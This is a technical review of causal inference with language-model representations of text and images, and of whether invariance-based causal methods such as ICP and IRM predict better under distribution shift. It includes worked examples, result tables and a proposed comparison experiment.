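Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use texts that a language model has written or repeated word for word. If the model is open, researchers can read the internal numbers from which it produced the text. If they also turn off random sampling, these numbers determine the text exactly and so contain every confounder in it.

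This guarantee applies to the numbers for all tokens together. In practice, Imai and Nakamura use only the 4,096 numbers for the last token, an approximation that worked well in their simulations.

The researchers show the texts to randomly chosen readers, so differences between readers do not confound the comparison. But other features of the texts can still confound it. For instance, biographies of politicians with military experience may also differ in length or in what they say about education. The method's most important assumption, separability, is that someone could change the treatment feature without changing any other feature that affects the outcome.

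The internal numbers also reveal the treatment, so adjusting for all of them would leave no overlap. The method avoids this as follows:

1. A neural network compresses the internal numbers into a smaller set, called the deconfounder. It then predicts the reader's response from this set, once with the treatment feature and once without it.
2. Training rewards only accurate predictions of the response. Unlike Veitch and colleagues' method, it does not reward predicting the treatment.
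3. A second model estimates π, the probability that a text has the treatment feature given the deconfounder.
4. The analyst combines the predictions and probabilities, using different parts of the data to train the models and to estimate the effect.

If μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted responses with and without the feature, a text that has it contributes

μ₁ − μ₀ + (Y − μ₁) / π

to the average. For example, the predicted ratings of a biography might be 60 with military experience and 55 without it. If π is 0.2 and the reader gives a rating of 70, the contribution is 5 + 10/0.2 = 55. Single contributions can be far from the true effect, but the errors tend to cancel in the average. This is the same kind of correction that researchers use for model-generated labels. It cannot repair a deconfounder that has dropped a confounder, because both the predictions and the probabilities depend on it.

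Imai and Nakamura applied the method to an earlier experiment in which 1,886 people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. They had the language model Llama 3 repeat each biography, then estimated the effect of mentioning military experience.

| Method | Estimated effect on the rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Earlier method, predicted responses only | −4.3 | −4.31 to −4.24 |
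| Earlier method by Gui and Veitch | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

An effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe. The two earlier methods estimated every treatment probability at below 1% or above 99%, which left almost no comparable biographies.

The estimate of 4.9 is more plausible, but nobody knows the true effect. Only 362 of the 5,291 ratings were for biographies with the treatment. Each biography received about four ratings on average, so those 362 ratings probably came from fewer than 100 biographies. But the analysis treats the ratings as independent.

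A person also defined the treatment. A biography counted as mentioning military experience if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army". By this rule, a biography that says a candidate "served in the Navy" doesn't count unless it also contains one of the three words.

Researchers can partly check separability by looking for extreme treatment probabilities. In simulations where the treatment and the confounder were topics that shared many keywords, these probabilities were often close to zero and every method did badly. A more direct check is to change only the treatment feature in each text and collect new ratings, but what counts as changing nothing else must be determined by a person or with a model.

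### How much the representation matters

A later paper, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, uses the same approach when the text contains only the confounders. It reanalyses 75,324 posts on the Chinese social network Weibo to study what happens after the authorities censor a user's post. With internal representations from Llama 3 or Gemma 3, the estimates suggest that the user posts less and that a larger share of their later posts gets censored. With embeddings from the widely used Sentence-BERT model, censoring a post appears instead to reduce later censorship.

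Changing the representation therefore reversed the sign of the estimate, even though the posts were the same. The internal numbers have a theoretical advantage because the model can reproduce the post from them, while an ordinary embedding may have lost some information about the confounders. But no experiment has shown which estimate is right.

The paper also tests the approach on more than 9,000 photographs of protests. People rate night-time scenes as more violent, partly because they more often show fire, smoke or police. Adjusting for an image model's internal numbers reduced the estimated effect of darkness by more than half. When the same kind of network worked directly from the 786,432 colour values in each photograph, the estimate was much larger. The two estimates differ in the direction one would expect if the internal numbers capture the violent content better, but the true effect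 of darkness on ratings is unknown.

The size of the network also affected the estimates in a simulation where the true effect was 1 and the confounders influenced the outcome far more than the treatment did. With a well-chosen network, the average error was 1.7, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 96.5% of the time. A larger network kept information that predicted only the treatment, which brought back the overlap problem. Its average error was 3.3, and its intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time. The designers of the well-chosen network knew how the data had been generated, but with real data, researchers have to choose a network by how well it predicts responses to new texts.

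### Choosing the treatment feature

In all of these methods, someone names the treatment before the analysis, but one name can cover several versions of the treatment. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with texts about the Hong Kong protests and found that a feature's effect depended critically on where in the text it appeared. Mentioning the feature is therefore a single treatment only if the researcher also specifies its position or averages over positions.

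In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) use an algorithm to find the treatment feature. In their main example, an instructor wants to write a course description that attracts more students. The algorithm looks for the feature with the largest effect on enrolment and gives each description a score for it between 0 and 1. Turning the feature on gives more weight to descriptions with high scores, and turning it off gives more weight to those with low scores. The scores cannot reach 0 or 1, which preserves overlap.

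For example, suppose two equally common descriptions of the same course have formality scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and would attract 40 and 60 students. Average enrolment is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 with formality turned on and 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58 with it turned off, so the effect of formality is −16 students.

The algorithm could find such a feature without anyone suggesting formality. But in Wibisono and Wang's method, an analyst still has to decide which parts of a description may change. Otherwise the algorithm might find that computer science attracts more students than chemistry, which doesn't help someone teaching chemistry. The analyst also chooses which background facts to adjust for and how broad the feature may be. Someone then has to compare high- and low-scoring descriptions to work out what the feature means.

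## Do causal methods on raw inputs predict better under new conditions?

Many machine learning researchers turned to causality because they wanted predictions that stay accurate when conditions change. This requires less of a representation than estimating an effect does, because a predictor needs only features whose relation to the target stays the same. It does not need a causal graph or the right scale for each variable.

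### Why causes should remain good predictors

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* uses a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms:

Y := C₁ + C₂ + U
S₁ := Y + U₁
S₂ := Y + U₂

The causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. Suppose someone trains linear predictors of Y in one population and uses them in another, where an outside change has raised C₁, C₂ and S₁ by t each but left the equation for Y unchanged. The last two rows of the table follow from the same equations.

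| Columns used to predict Y | Mean squared error in the new population | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, C₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁, C₂, S₂ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C₁, C₂, S₁, S₂ | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| C₁ | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| C₁, S₁, S₂ | 0.4 + 0.04t² | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The predictor that uses both causes has the same error for every t, because it relies only on the equation for Y. The predictor that uses all four columns is the most accurate when nothing shifts. But it gives S₁ a weight of one-third, so a shift of t in that symptom moves the prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the error.

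Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, uses this stability to look for causes. It tests whether each subset of columns has the same relation to Y in all training environments. It then returns the columns that appear in every subset that passes. If no environment changes the mechanism behind Y, the returned columns are causes of Y, barring errors in the tests.

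The method can miss causes when the environments are too similar. If the training data come from two populations that differ only in C₁, all eight subsets that contain C₁ pass, and the method returns only C₁ because it is the one column they share. A predictor based on C₁ does badly in the new population because it does not account for the shift in C₂.

Invariant causal prediction also needs the candidate causes as columns in the data. A 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ subsets of pixels, and there is no reason to expect any of them to be the set of the target's causes.

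### Learning stable features from pixels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the stable features instead of choosing them from a list. Its motivating example is a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the relation between pastures and cows is unstable, and a method could use that difference to discard the background.

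Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for an encoder Φ and a classifier w such that the same w is the best classifier in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being a minimiser of Rᵉ(· ∘ Φ) for every e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty with strength λ:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

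The penalty is positive if slightly scaling the network's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, and reversed the link between colour and label in the test.

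| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Labels that match the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Correct log-odds given the colour | 1.39 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Correct log-odds given the shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A network that relied on colour would learn log-odds of about 1.73 from the pooled training data. That is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so IRM penalises the network in both. A network that relied on shape could use log-odds of 1.10 in both environments and avoid the penalty. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the training data, scored about 17% on the test digits, while IRM scored about 67%. A network that identified every shape correctly and ignored colour would have scored 75%.

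### Features that only look stable

Two training environments were enough for the digits because colour was the only misleading feature. With more misleading features, some combination of them can look stable by accident. Suppose the colours of the ground and the sky both help to distinguish cows from camels. Within each kind of animal, the two colours vary independently, each with variance 1. The table gives the averages for pictures of cows, and those for camels have the opposite sign.

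| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground colour | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Sky colour | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | −3 |

The sum has the same relation to the label in countries 1 and 2, so IRM would accept it as a stable feature, and using it would lower the training loss. In country 3 the relation reverses. Including country 3 in the training data would have revealed this.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, with linear mixing, IRM finds the correct predictor if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on some of the unstable features. A photograph may have thousands of unstable features, while researchers usually have only a handful of environments.

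A nonlinear network could rely on stable features for pictures like those in training and on unstable features for all others. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a network can come very close to the best possible value of IRM's penalised objective. If the new environment is different enough, the network gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained network on nearly every picture. If the unstable features' relationship to the label has also reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

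### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

In 2021, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, published DomainBed, a common set of tests for methods that aim to predict well under new conditions. One of its data sets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A method trains on three styles and then classifies pictures in the fourth. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ordinary training carefully, it matched the methods designed for new conditions on average. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with poorly tuned ordinary training.

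One possible explanation is that the special methods failed to find the causal variables in the pixels. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt avoided that problem in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) by using 16 prediction tasks with named columns, on subjects such as health and employment. They picked out the likely causes from knowledge of each subject. Predictors that used all the columns were more accurate in new domains than predictors that used only the likely causes. So even a method that recovered the right variables from raw data might not have predicted better.

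Defenders of causal methods can reply that the theory guarantees a stable error but not necessarily a low one. In the skin cancer model, the predictor that uses both causes has a lower error than the one that uses all four columns only when t is above 2.45, almost two and a half standard deviations of the symptom's noise. Many differences between real populations may be smaller than that. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* points out that the available environments are often not enough to determine which features are stable.

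Missing causes also hurt causal predictors. If the table has no column for C₂, predicting from the only recorded cause gives an error of 2 + t². Adding both symptoms reduces the error to 0.4 + 0.04t², which is lower for every t, because the symptoms contain information about the missing cause. Tables about health or employment rarely list every cause of the outcome, so this could explain part of Nastl and Hardt's result. Missing a cause is a different problem from having no named variables, and a better encoder would not solve it if the recordings contain no trace of that cause.

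### A few labels from the new population

Causal knowledge can be more useful when an analyst also has some labelled cases from the new population. The analyst can train one predictor on the old data for each plausible subset of columns, then use the new cases to choose among them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* proves that, above a fixed minimum, the number of new cases needed to choose between two linear predictors is inversely proportional to the difference between their errors, and that no method can avoid this dependence.

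In the skin cancer model with t = 3, the predictor that uses both causes and the stable symptom has an error 0.83 lower than the one that uses all four columns. With t = 1.2, the errors differ by only 0.007, so choosing between them takes about 125 times as many cases, apart from that minimum. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the shift is large. It can also shorten the list of subsets to choose from. In a simulation with moderate shifts, four labelled cases were too few to rule out the bad predictors, while eight gave a clearly lower error.

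The paper also tested the approach on sensor readings from the light tunnel after a change that strongly shifted the data. A predictor trained in the ordinary way on the old data had the highest error, and invariant causal prediction did better. The new procedure reached a low error with only a few labelled readings. Causal methods helped in this real case, but the data had named columns. On gene activity data, invariant causal prediction found no subset of genes with a stable relation to the target, probably because many unrecorded genes affected the results.

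The task was to predict the average brightness of the three lights using photographs from the tunnel. The training photographs came from the standard set-up and from two others with a different aperture or shutter speed. IRM and ordinary training produced very similar predictors, and both had high errors under a new condition. The paper attributes this to too few different environments and to the flexibility of the pretrained CLIP features.

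### Letting the data choose what should stay stable

IRM requires the probability of each label, given the features, to be the same everywhere. This can be the wrong requirement. If a disease causes the recorded symptoms and is more common in one hospital than another, the same symptoms indicate different probabilities of disease in the two hospitals, while the distribution of symptoms among people with the disease stays the same.

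Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, let the data choose among three requirements:

- The distribution of the label, given the features, is the same in every environment.
- The distribution of the features, given the label, is the same in every environment.
- The overall distribution of the features is the same in every environment.

Their method measures how far the learned features violate each requirement and gives the most weight to the one they violate least. On data simulated from published causal graphs, it chose the correct requirement in 75% to 95% of runs. They then compared its accuracy with that of other methods on image data, including VLCS and OfficeHome, two more data sets from DomainBed.

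| Accuracy under new conditions | Ordinary training | IRM | Behnam and Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.2% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| PACS photographs, whole network trained | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the coloured digits, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. IRM's score is also far below the 67% from the original experiment, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the details of training. Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low score to its imposing the wrong requirement. But if the mix of digits is the same in every environment, a digit's shape meets all three requirements, so IRM's requirement would not have prevented it from using shape.

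The gains of two to four points on the other data sets are consistent, but Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy on the test images. Ordinary training has no penalty to tune, and nobody could tune one this way for a condition they had not yet seen. The gains also come from training a small network on top of a fixed, pretrained one. The advantage disappeared in the one comparison where they trained the whole network, but that comparison used photographs, which resemble the pretraining images and left little room for improvement. It therefore does not rule out a gain on sketches or cartoons.

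### When the mechanism behind the target changes

All the guarantees for predictors based on causes assume that the mechanism that produces the target stays the same. Goddard and Xiang (2026) drop this assumption in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They instead require unlabelled data from the new environment and at least one recorded effect of the target whose mechanism has not changed.

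For example, suppose a blood test averages 8 in 50-year-olds with a disease and 2 in those without it, in every hospital. A new hospital has test results but no diagnoses, and its 50-year-olds average 5. The share p who have the disease must satisfy

8p + 2(1 − p) = 5

so p is 50%. Repeating this for every age gives a new relation between age and disease without any new diagnoses. The calculation resembles the correction for mildew rates in a new region when the model's error rates stay the same.

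In simulations where the causes' influence on the target changed between training and test, Goddard and Xiang's method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. They also used sensor readings from the light tunnel to predict whether the green light was at a low, medium or high level. The training data covered two ranges of green brightness, and the test data covered the third. Ordinary methods averaged at most about 50% accuracy when the test range was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium. The neural-network version of their method was more accurate in all three cases.

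Part of this advantage may come from the unlabelled test data, which the ordinary methods did not use. The method also has to search through combinations of named columns, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns. To use it on photographs, one would first need an encoder that returned a suitable effect of the target as a separate number.

### Could more varied data do the same job?

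Pretraining on pictures from many places can reduce a network's reliance on pastures, as with the scans from a thousand hospitals. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that cope with changed conditions, but it does not show whether causal training methods or varied data are better for producing such agents.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) gives an example in which a little varied training data is not enough to make predictions reliable after an intervention. Two yes-or-no attributes, A and B, determine where a point lies on a plane. B always equals A in 39,600 training points, and an intervention sets B at random in another 400. A network trained to predict A was 99.97% accurate when B equalled A but only 58.6% accurate when B was random, apparently because B is easier to infer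 from a point's position. Giving the 400 points as much total weight as the others raised accuracy when B was random to 68.7%.

Their method also requires the learned features for A and B to be independent of each other among the intervened points. They report that this makes predictions more robust than ordinary training, including on face images and text. The method needs labels for both attributes and a record of which one someone intervened on. More points with a random B would probably also have helped, so the practical choice depends on whether those points or this extra information is easier to get.

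A fair comparison could use the light tunnel. The task might be to predict the red light's brightness from photographs, with a filter's angle as a misleading clue. In training, the angle would follow the brightness, more closely in some environments than in others.

1. Researchers start every method from the same pretrained network and train the whole network.
2. They give a causal method and ordinary training the same photographs. A third network gets ordinary training and extra photographs from more varied conditions, which cost as much as it cost to set up the separate environments.
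3. They choose every setting without using labels from the test conditions.
4. They test all three networks while moving the relation between angle and brightness further and further from anything in the training or pretraining data, until it reverses.
5. They repeat the causal method with the environment labels shuffled.

Extra photographs should reduce the error within the range of conditions they cover. Beyond that range, the error of a network that still used the angle should grow, as it does with t² in the skin cancer model. A causal method that had found stable features would keep the same error at every distance. If the causal method's error stayed the same while the error of the network with extra photographs grew, the method would provide a benefit that varied data had not.

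Shuffling the environment labels tests whether the gain comes from differences between the environments. Shuffling makes the environments statistically alike, so any gain that remained would have to come from something else. Even if the network with extra photographs also kept the same error throughout, the causal method could still be worthwhile if it needed less data to reach that error.
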